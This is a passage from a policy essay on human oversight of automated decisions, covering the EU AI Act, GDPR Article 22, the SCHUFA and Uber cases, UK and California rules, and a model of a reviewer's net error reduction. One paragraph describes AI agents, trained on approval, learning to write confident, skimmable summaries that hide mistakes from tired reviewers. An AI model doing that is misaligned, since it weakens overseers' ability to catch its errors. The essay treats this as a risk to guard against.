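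Some evidence suggests that people value procedure for more than correcting errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered safeguards such as an appeal to a person. Having a person make the final decision raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by about 28 points, and offering an appeal raised it by about 16.

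Respondents didn't value appeals more when a system made more mistakes, which suggests they wanted appeals for more than correcting mistakes. Any change in the value of an appeal between the lowest and highest error rates was smaller than the five points the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. The results for human involvement itself were less clear and didn't establish whether its value rose with the error rate or held steady. But every system wrongly rejected at least 10% of qualified applicants, so there were always mistakes to correct, and respondents weren't told how well the appeals worked. The preferences of job seekers are evidence that a lower error rate wouldn't satisfy everyone, but they don't settle what employers owe job seekers.

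### A reviewer without power

Many reviewers can't change a decision or answer for it. Crootof and colleagues describe the clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only reply, "that's all the computer will let me do." A driver can explain his problem and she may agree with him, but she can't change the result. She can't take responsibility for it, although she may be blamed. Manheim and Homewood say that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight". A defender of filters can add that a bank would be more honest to remove its officers if it will never give them time or authority.

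The usual reply is that this calls for better review. The clerk fails the driver because she can't change the decision, and this view requires that she can. The bank could give its officers fewer files and real authority, and have them form an opinion before they see the score. The work itself matters too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of jobs and software. It accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

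A bank can test whether such changes have worked. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with trials. A checklist can confirm that the officers have had training and that a stop button exists. A trial measures whether they notice and correct the system's errors while supervising it for a set time. Trials cost more and need people who know how to run experiments, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

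Better review isn't always possible, however. No one can consider each action of an agent that takes thousands an hour, and Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision of some systems may be out of reach. Someone who holds that a person must be able to change each decision then has to say either that the organisation shouldn't automate those decisions or that they don't matter enough to need a person. Defenders of human review also need to say beforehand how well a reviewer has to perform. Otherwise they can treat every failure as a sign that the review should have been better, and no evidence could count against requiring it.

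## The case that neither guardrails nor reviewers are enough

The third view puts the burden of proof on the organisation that relies on a reviewer or a filter. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable.

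### What the policies ask of people

Some of the policies restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can avoid them by adding a clerk who clicks "approve". Others give an official the final say. The most demanding also require the official to play a meaningful part, for instance by understanding the algorithm's output. Green objects to the last two kinds because people in the studies he reviews struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, so a right to disagree does little. He still held this view in February 2025, when Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quoted him as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases.

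The EDPS's 2025 paper supports him with a list of mistaken assumptions about oversight, each paired with a real system. Four of these assumptions matter most for people who review scores.

Organisations assume that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. When staff rely this heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The officers' agreement with the tool doesn't show that they were wrong, though, because the score may have been right.

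Organisations also assume that reviewers know how to use a score. In the Basque Country, police used a tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, and courts received the scores. Judges and officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret them. A judge who sees "high risk" may not know whether it means severe violence in one case in three or one in fifty.

A third assumption is that people can use their formal power to override a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

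The last assumption, that reviewers can make up for a poor system, does not always hold. IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its providers relied on doctors to catch the bad suggestions. Many doctors had neither the time nor enough understanding of the software to challenge it.

The EDPS chose these cases as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Some also had obvious remedies. Poland, for example, could have lifted the bans and hired more advisers, as people who want a reviewer in every case would recommend. Green's followers would add that the job centres should then have checked whether the advisers changed the right categories.

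### Skills that fade

A reviewer who passes such a check may not stay good at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August 2026, argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that operators get less practice as a machine does more, yet must take over when it fails. Agents make this worse because their users must follow a long plan as it runs and also give the repeated approvals that Brandwine described.

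At the plumber's bank, an officer who assessed borrowers by hand for ten years knows that self-employed people often have a second account. A colleague hired last year has only seen files with a score. If an agent starts collecting the documents and drafting the decisions, the experienced officer will get out of practice at assessing borrowers, and the newer one may never learn how.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and tired reviewers tend to approve summaries that are confident and easy to skim. Training can then reward agents for writing such summaries, which makes mistakes harder to spot and approval more automatic.

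This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from related fields, such as aviation and essay writing with chatbots, or from software developers' accounts of their own boredom. A critic could object that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper's response is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference makes it harder for people to adapt, but they still could.

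Its remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's and regularly do the work without AI. Employers can also plant known errors, called canaries, and give a reviewer a break or more training if she misses them. Airport security already uses a similar method. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. Planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper admits, and reviewers may learn to look for them instead of real errors. But they let an employer repeat its test, which matters because evidence that an agency gathered before launch will go out of date if skills fade as the paper predicts.

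### How a weak check protects a bad system

Green's second flaw would matter even if reviewers did no harm themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, who had objected to a judge's use of a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing him. The court allowed such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because judges remain free to disagree with them. That freedom helped make the score lawful, but it protects defendants much less than the court assumed if judges can't tell which scores are wrong.

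Green also discusses Detroit, where police defended facial recognition by saying that people check its matches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after the software matched his photograph to blurred footage from a shop. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had made mistakes, but blaming them didn't explain why the department had relied on them to catch bad matches.

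Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control of the Airbus A330 to the pilots and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall it. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The correct response was to push the nose down, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time they worked against each other.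 Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning came back, so the right action set off the alarm. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed training and the design of the warnings among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

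On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the crash and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023. The appeal court's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the companies' faults. Airbus had underrated the danger of the sensor failure and been slow to tell airlines about it. Air France hadn't trained its crews for the situation and had made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. The ruling isn't final, because both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

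The ruling supports Elish's account of the crash, but it shows that blame doesn't have to stay with the operator. She wrote mainly about public perceptions of blame, which form soon after an accident, whereas this conviction took seventeen years. She accepts that moral crumple zones don't always appear. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story broke, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Her concept doesn't clear every operator of blame, either. She says the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

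People who review scores can end up in the same position, usually without the publicity. A Polish adviser, for example, might have done so if her manager had banned overrides.

### Proof before use

Green wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. Suppose a city's welfare office wants to score benefit claims for fraud and have caseworkers check the scores. The office would first have to justify using a score for this decision at all. It would also need evidence that the checking works, which it could gather by testing caseworkers on old claims with known outcomes, under a realistic deadline. It would then publish its case, and the city council would vote on it. The office couldn't use the algorithm until it had passed both stages. A national agency could replace the council vote with notice-and-comment, in which the agency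 publishes a proposal and considers the public's responses before it decides.

This reverses the usual default, under which an agency may use an algorithm as long as a person is involved. It is harder to apply to the plumber's bank, which has no voters. A financial regulator could demand the same evidence, but then experts would be supervising the bank without the democratic approval that Green considers essential.

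Some people would object that weak review is better than none, since even a poor reviewer might notice that a claimant is dead or that a debt has an extra zero. If the trial finds that the caseworkers correct almost nothing, Green thinks the office should give up the algorithm or find an arrangement that works, rather than remove the caseworkers and let the algorithm run alone. But a city that is short of money may do just that, and then someone wrongly accused of fraud has no one to phone.

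An appeal to a person would fill part of this gap, but Green sees limits to review after the fact. In this case, the city may already have stopped the claimant's benefits, and the official who hears the appeal may trust the same score. It would be better to separate two jobs that policies tend to merge. The city can employ someone who can hear claimants and change results, because people are owed that, without citing her as evidence that the algorithm is safe.

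Choosing who should judge the evidence is harder. The welfare office would be arguing for software it already wants. Councillors can decide whether their city should score poor people for fraud, which is a question of values, but few of them could tell whether a trial used a realistic caseload. They also answer mostly to voters who will never claim the benefit. The EDPS summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. His proposal would rotate auditors, involve several people or bodies in each decision, let people sue, and publish the results of tests of human oversight.

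These measures would help, but Green's standard applies to councils too. If councillors approve every algorithm, their vote reassures the public without protecting anyone, just as a weak reviewer does. Someone would have to check whether councillors ever reject a bad algorithm.

Requiring proof can also favour an agency's current practice. If caseworkers now decide alone and wrongly accuse many people, nobody has to justify that, while an algorithm that would wrongly accuse fewer cannot be used until it has been tested. It is therefore fairer to compare the algorithm with current practice, and the amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

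### The same demand for guardrails

Green wrote about reviewers, but a filter can also falsely reassure people. The EDPS counts systems that run on predefined rules as automated decision-making, whether or not they use AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used such a rule to spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. People wrote the rule and software applied it consistently, but it produced false debts for people with irregular work. Testing the rule on a few hundred old cases with full payslips would have exposed the problem.

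Filters are easier to test than people in one respect. The bank can run last year's applications through its half-income cap overnight, without the risk that the result will change because someone is watching, as it may with human reviewers. But this test shows only how many applicants the cap would have stopped. To learn how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to some of them and wait. Learned classifiers, such as a payslip check, also need repeated testing, because forgers change their methods once the check starts to catch them.

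Two safeguards that pass separate tests may still work badly together. Suppose ten files in every hundred contain an error and a new filter removes eight of those ten. The officer now gets 92 files, two of which contain errors. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when failures are rare, so she may miss both, even though she would have caught most of the ten without the filter. The bank would discover this only by testing the filter and the officer together, under her real caseload and deadlines.

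## What the law accepts as human oversight

Under the main rules in the EU, the UK and California, human oversight depends on whether a person knew enough and had enough power to change what the system did. Under some of these rules, it also depends on whether the person really looked at the case. The rules don't set an error rate that a reviewer or a filter has to reach.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to arrange human oversight of certain systems. Data protection law in the EU and the UK, like California's privacy rules, instead adds duties when no person took part in a decision. A filter that refuses loans by itself can therefore be legal under data protection law, even though it doesn't count as human involvement.

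### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight duty covers high-risk systems, which normally include models that score people's creditworthiness. Suppose the plumber's bank also lends in Ireland, using a model it bought from a software firm. Under the Act, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 14 mostly covers how the provider must build the product.

Paragraph 1 of the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the system to be designed so that natural persons (humans, not companies) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 3 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people responsible for oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

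Under the list, a loan officer in Dublin must be able to understand what the model can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, read a 12% score correctly and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to ignore or reverse the score "in any particular situation" and stop the system safely.

The word "effectively" gives some support to people who want proof that oversight works. But the article doesn't specify how many errors the officer should catch or how to measure this. It also requires only that she be able to remain aware of automation bias, not that she resist it.

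### Could a built-in filter be enough?

A company that wants to count its filters as human oversight would start with paragraph 3, because a filter is a measure that a provider can build into a system. It could also cite Recital 73, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the EU law, which says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints that the system can't override. A hard cap on loan size, enforced outside the model, fits that description well.

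The company would argue that paragraph 3 requires built-in measures or deployer measures, not necessarily both, and that Recital 73 gives constraints as an example of an oversight measure. It would add that the abilities in paragraph 4 apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and that it may not be appropriate to expect a person to follow an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. Finally, it would argue that the purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that tested constraints may do this better than a tired reviewer.

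This is a serious argument, but the text is against it. Paragraph 3 specifies where a measure is located and doesn't suggest that the measure can replace the person. A stop button and a display that warns the officer about unusual inputs are also built in, but they are useless without someone to press the button or read the warning. Recital 73 doesn't treat constraints as sufficient either. The sentence that mentions them also says that the system should respond to its human operator and that the people overseeing it should have the necessary competence, training and authority. In any case, a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it.

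The company also has a difficulty with paragraph 2, under which human oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, including risk management, accuracy and robustness. A filter that blocks bad outputs falls naturally under those other requirements. If it also counted as human oversight, the company would be using the same safeguard to deal with a risk and with whatever risk that safeguard left.

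So a filter can support human oversight, as the income check does when it sends a file to an officer, but it can't replace a human overseer. If the provider offered only the half-income cap, nobody could reverse a score or stop the model, and the system would not comply with paragraph 4.

The company's argument is stronger on how much the person has to do. Article 14 requires that someone be able to reverse an output, which isn't the same as requiring that someone examine every output. A bank might comply by letting the system decide most cases while trained staff monitor it, look into any case they choose, and reverse the result or halt the model. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person could be a switch and not a gate. It is unclear how far a regulator would let a bank go, since "appropriate and proportionate" could mean light oversight for small loans and much heavier oversight for mortgages.

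A filter may also fall outside the Act. Recital 12 says that the definition of an AI system shouldn't cover software that only executes rules defined by people. If the bank had no model and refused loans solely by its half-income cap, it would probably owe no human oversight under Article 14. In that case, the human judgement encoded in the cap would exempt the bank from the duty rather than satisfy it.

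### Staff who must have authority

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This makes it even harder to count a filter as the overseer, because nobody can train a filter or give it authority over a loan. An employer like the Polish job centres whose managers banned overrides would also breach this requirement, because advisers under such a ban lack the necessary authority.

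The bank must also monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to pose a serious enough risk. The Act treats the monitoring duty as fulfilled if a bank follows the internal governance rules in financial services law, but the bank must still assign competent people.

The Act does require people to check each decision for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera feed against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of the two checks could be enough as a record.

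Where the article's drafters wanted to require human approval, they wrote that no action may follow without confirmation, but they included no such rule for credit scores.

Paragraph 5 makes an exception to this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers two verifications disproportionate. Police could therefore be exempt in cases like the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, which the rule seems made for, and where a false match can put someone in jail. Two checkers may also make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred photograph, and the text doesn't require either to look for other evidence.

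### Adding a reviewer doesn't change the risk category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a software firm can't avoid these duties by stating in its manual that a loan officer must confirm every score. In the use cases listed in the Act's Annex III, a system is high-risk because of the purpose its provider intends for it, and a person's involvement doesn't change that purpose. The draft treats human oversight as something a high-risk system needs.

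Systems on the list that do only minor work can qualify for a narrow exemption, and a person's role can be evidence that they do. If a tool only tidies up a report that an employee has already finished, her role helps show that the tool isn't making the assessment. Systems that profile people can't qualify, which rules out a typical credit score. The European Commission also says that a provider can't qualify by splitting a system into individually harmless modules if their joint output materially influences decisions about people.

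The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. Even a final version would only give the Commission's interpretation, which a court could disagree with.

The duties for Annex III systems, which include credit scoring systems, were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

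A provider that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The planned standard for human oversight, EN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. European Parliament Research reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, so EN 18229-1 was still in development then. Providers therefore have a list of abilities that overseers need but no agreed European method for showing that overseers have them.

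### When the score is already the decision

EU data protection law has dealt with human review for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It covers simple software as well as AI, so the half-income cap's simplicity doesn't exempt it. The meaning of "solely" is important because a company could try to avoid the article by adding a person at the end of the process.

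The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that it made no decisions, because its clients decided whom to lend to.

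The EU's highest court disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant before anyone at the bank acted.

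The CJEU was also worried that OQ would be unable to get the explanation she was entitled to. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring. The bank would have to, but couldn't, because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

The judgment makes it risky to rely on an employee who signs whatever the score suggests. But the court didn't define "strongly", so nobody can derive a permitted rate of agreement from the judgment. The court also ruled on a score that one company passes to another, whereas the Irish branch runs its own model. The worry about a gap is therefore weaker there, although a low score would determine the result just as firmly. If officers in the middle band almost always follow the recommendation, the bank should expect a regulator to ask whether they decide anything, though agreement alone wouldn't settle that question.

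Under Article 22, a company may make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A filter can therefore make the first decision alone in these cases, as long as someone with real power to change it is available afterwards.

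### Uber's two reviewers

Several drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged cases, which a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's description as showing meaningful human intervention, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

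The drivers won on appeal in April 2023. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that the court looked at the facts and found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act. Another summary, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, confirms that the court held that the decision was solely automated.

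The process had several strengths on paper, including a specialist team, written protocols and two votes, but the appeal court found no evidence that the reviewers engaged with drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after the first block and then decided on the basis of that conversation. The loan officer learned about the plumber's second account through this kind of conversation. Two employees who look at the same fraud signal and never ask the driver about it may have no way to discover that it is wrong.

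The judges also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the disclosure order. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* says that Uber had given more detail about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling behind the decision. ADCU is a drivers' union that helped bring the case, so this is one side's account.

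On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a much larger fine against Uber, almost €825 million, over the same article. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerns events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or for customer ratings that were too low. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

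In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human." If a review restores a driver's account only after a week, he has still lost a week's income.

Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The company has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber also has a practical argument for instant suspension, since a fraudulent account can do more damage while it waits for review. But if instant suspension is justified, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, because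 a later review doesn't turn the suspension into a human decision.

In the Dutch class action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each trip and chooses the driver. No person could sensibly approve each of those choices while a passenger waits. If the claim succeeds, adding reviewers won't fix the breach, and Uber will need a legal exception or a different way of setting pay.

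### The UK test

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

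The new law is also more permissive. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the shift as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The plumber's bank may refuse applicants at 15% or above without an officer, as long as it tells them about the decision and lets them comment, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

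The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 sets out what would make human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while her review can still affect the outcome. She needs the authority and discretion to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. She should also consider the data and factors behind the decision. She has to do all this for every person. The officer with six minutes per file probably meets the authority and training conditions, but if she has no time to read the bank statements, she may fail to consider the data behind each decision.

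Spot checks don't meet the legal test for human oversight. If an auditor reviews one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen have had no human involvement. Entering the data for an automated decision doesn't count either. The law also requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which reviewers may find hard to explain or challenge.

The draft also rejects the credit committee's claim. The ICO argues that design work isn't meaningful involvement because it happens long before any decision about a real person and so can't directly influence a specific outcome. But the committee's cap plainly does influence specific outcomes when it blocks loans above the limit. A better reason for the same conclusion is that the committee never considered the individual applicant.

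The ICO's example of the shop and its payment cards still gives defenders of filters some support. Under the draft guidance, a decision requires some evaluation or analysis of personal information. The guidance contrasts the card rule with a lettings platform that assesses tenants from their past behaviour, which clearly does make decisions. The half-income cap looks similar to the card rule, because the committee set the limit and the software compares two numbers.

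The cap falls between the two examples. It doesn't predict how an applicant will behave, which is a reason to think the rules on automated decisions don't cover it. But software has to work out her yearly income from her bank statements before the limit can be applied, and the result is an automatic refusal of credit, which the ICO lists among significant effects. A cautious bank would treat the cap as an automated decision. If a court disagreed, the cap would be outside these rules, but the committee still wouldn't have reviewed anyone's application. It is harder to argue that the cap is outside the rules under the EDPS's approach, which counts systems with predefined rules as automated decision-making.

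The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. On 13 November 2026, more than five months after the consultation closed, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming. The ICO's overview page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says that the finished text will inform a statutory code of practice. The central idea is unlikely to change much, because the ICO has held it since at least 2019, when it said that reviewers must not routinely apply a system's recommendation and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

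### What the regulator found among employers

The ICO published a report on recruitment on the same day as the draft. It had spoken with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores on a dashboard and picked the candidates by hand.

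The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager using a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. She can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button for each one.

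The legal status of a decision can differ between two people who applied for the same job on the same day, because a human decided on the candidate marked green and the software decided on the one marked red.

About 30 employers is a small group, and nothing suggests that they represent the whole country. The ICO says only that many were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters, but its survey makes the ICO's finding look plausible.

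The ICO lets employers either involve a person in every rejection or accept that the software decides and give candidates the safeguards. This choice is sensible because it removes much of the reason to pretend that a person decides. An employer with 5,000 applicants and one manager would be more honest to say that a machine rejected most of them, and to provide a working appeal, than to have the manager click "reject" 4,900 times. But this leaves the burden of appealing on candidates, who may not know that they have anything to appeal against.

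### California's definition

California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which they define as a business using the output to decide without human involvement.

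Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. All three conditions must be met, so a manager who only glances at candidates marked red would fail, even with full authority to hire them.

California's rule is close to the UK draft on what the reviewer does, but it differs from the SCHUFA judgment on how much she may rely on a score. An earlier Californian draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that part. A recruiter in California who reads the whole file and then gives the score great weight is now outside the rules, whereas the European court looks at how far the score determines the result. California's version is easier for a business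 to apply because it can check what its staff did without working out what swayed them. It is also easier to satisfy with a reviewer who studies every file but always accepts the tool's output.

The law covers a filter that rejects job applicants on its own. An employer can still use one, but generally has to notify applicants and let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

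In the table below, "a filter alone" means a rule-based filter with no human reviewer.

| Rule | What the person must be able to do | Could a filter alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (Annex III systems, from 2 December 2027) | Understand and monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | No, though it can support the people who oversee the system |
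| AI Act, Article 14(5) (remote biometric identification) | Verify and confirm each match separately from a second person, before anyone acts on it | No, but some police and border uses may be exempt from the two-person check |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence on the result, beyond a symbolic review | No. The decision is solely automated and needs a legal exception |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A (with the ICO's draft guidance) | Assess each case in time to change it, with authority, training and the relevant data | No, but the decision is usually allowed with safeguards, and a very simple rule may fall outside the test |
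| California's automated decision-making rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and make or change the decision | No. The business generally owes people notice and either an opt-out or a human appeal |

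## How to calculate what a review is worth

A bank could meet all of these legal tests even if its officers make its decisions worse. To find out whether they do, it needs three numbers: e, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong; c, the officers' catch rate; and f, their false-override rate.

The calculation is simplest for yes-or-no decisions, because an override always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. If the system proposed a loan amount instead, an officer could replace one wrong amount with another. The bank also has to define "wrong", which here means that a full investigation of the case would reverse the decision.

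### Errors removed and errors added

Officers override a share c of the wrong decisions and a share f of the correct ones. Added together, these give the override rate:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

The ec part consists of corrected errors, and the (1 − e)f part consists of new errors that the officers have introduced. The benefit of the review is the difference between them:

net share of errors removed = ec − (1 − e)f

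This is positive only if

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the system makes for every wrong one. If the system gets nine decisions right for each one it gets wrong, an officer's review helps the bank only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one.

Suppose the system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A careful officer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the 900 correct decisions. She fixes 40 errors and adds 9, which leaves 69. She overrides 49 decisions in total, a rate of 4.9%.

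Suppose another officer picks 4.9% of the files at random and reverses them. He fixes about 5 errors and overturns about 44 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises to about 139. A manager who looked only at override rates couldn't tell these two officers apart.

A hasty officer who catches 40% of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions also does harm, though much less, because she fixes 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 45 of the 900 correct decisions.

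| Reviewer | e | c | f | Override rate | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer | 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 100 | 69 |
| Random overrides | 10% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 100 | 139 |
| Hasty officer | 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 100 | 105 |
| Careful officer, better system | 2% | 40% | 1% | 1.8% | 20 | 22 |

Real reviewers can do much worse than the hasty officer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was wrong 25% of the time. They overrode 30.5% of the advice. They corrected the AI in 9.7% of all decisions and overrode correct advice in 20.8%, which gives a catch rate of about 39% and a false-override rate of about 28%. The ratio between those rates was 1.4, and it needed to be more than 3 to reduce errors. The error rate rose from 25% to about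 36%.

Overriding the same share at random would have raised it to about 40%, so the participants had some ability to spot bad advice, but not enough to justify so many overrides. They were ordinary people with some experience of used cars, and the researchers excluded professional dealers, so the result isn't an estimate of how a trained loan officer would do.

### Why a better system is harder to improve

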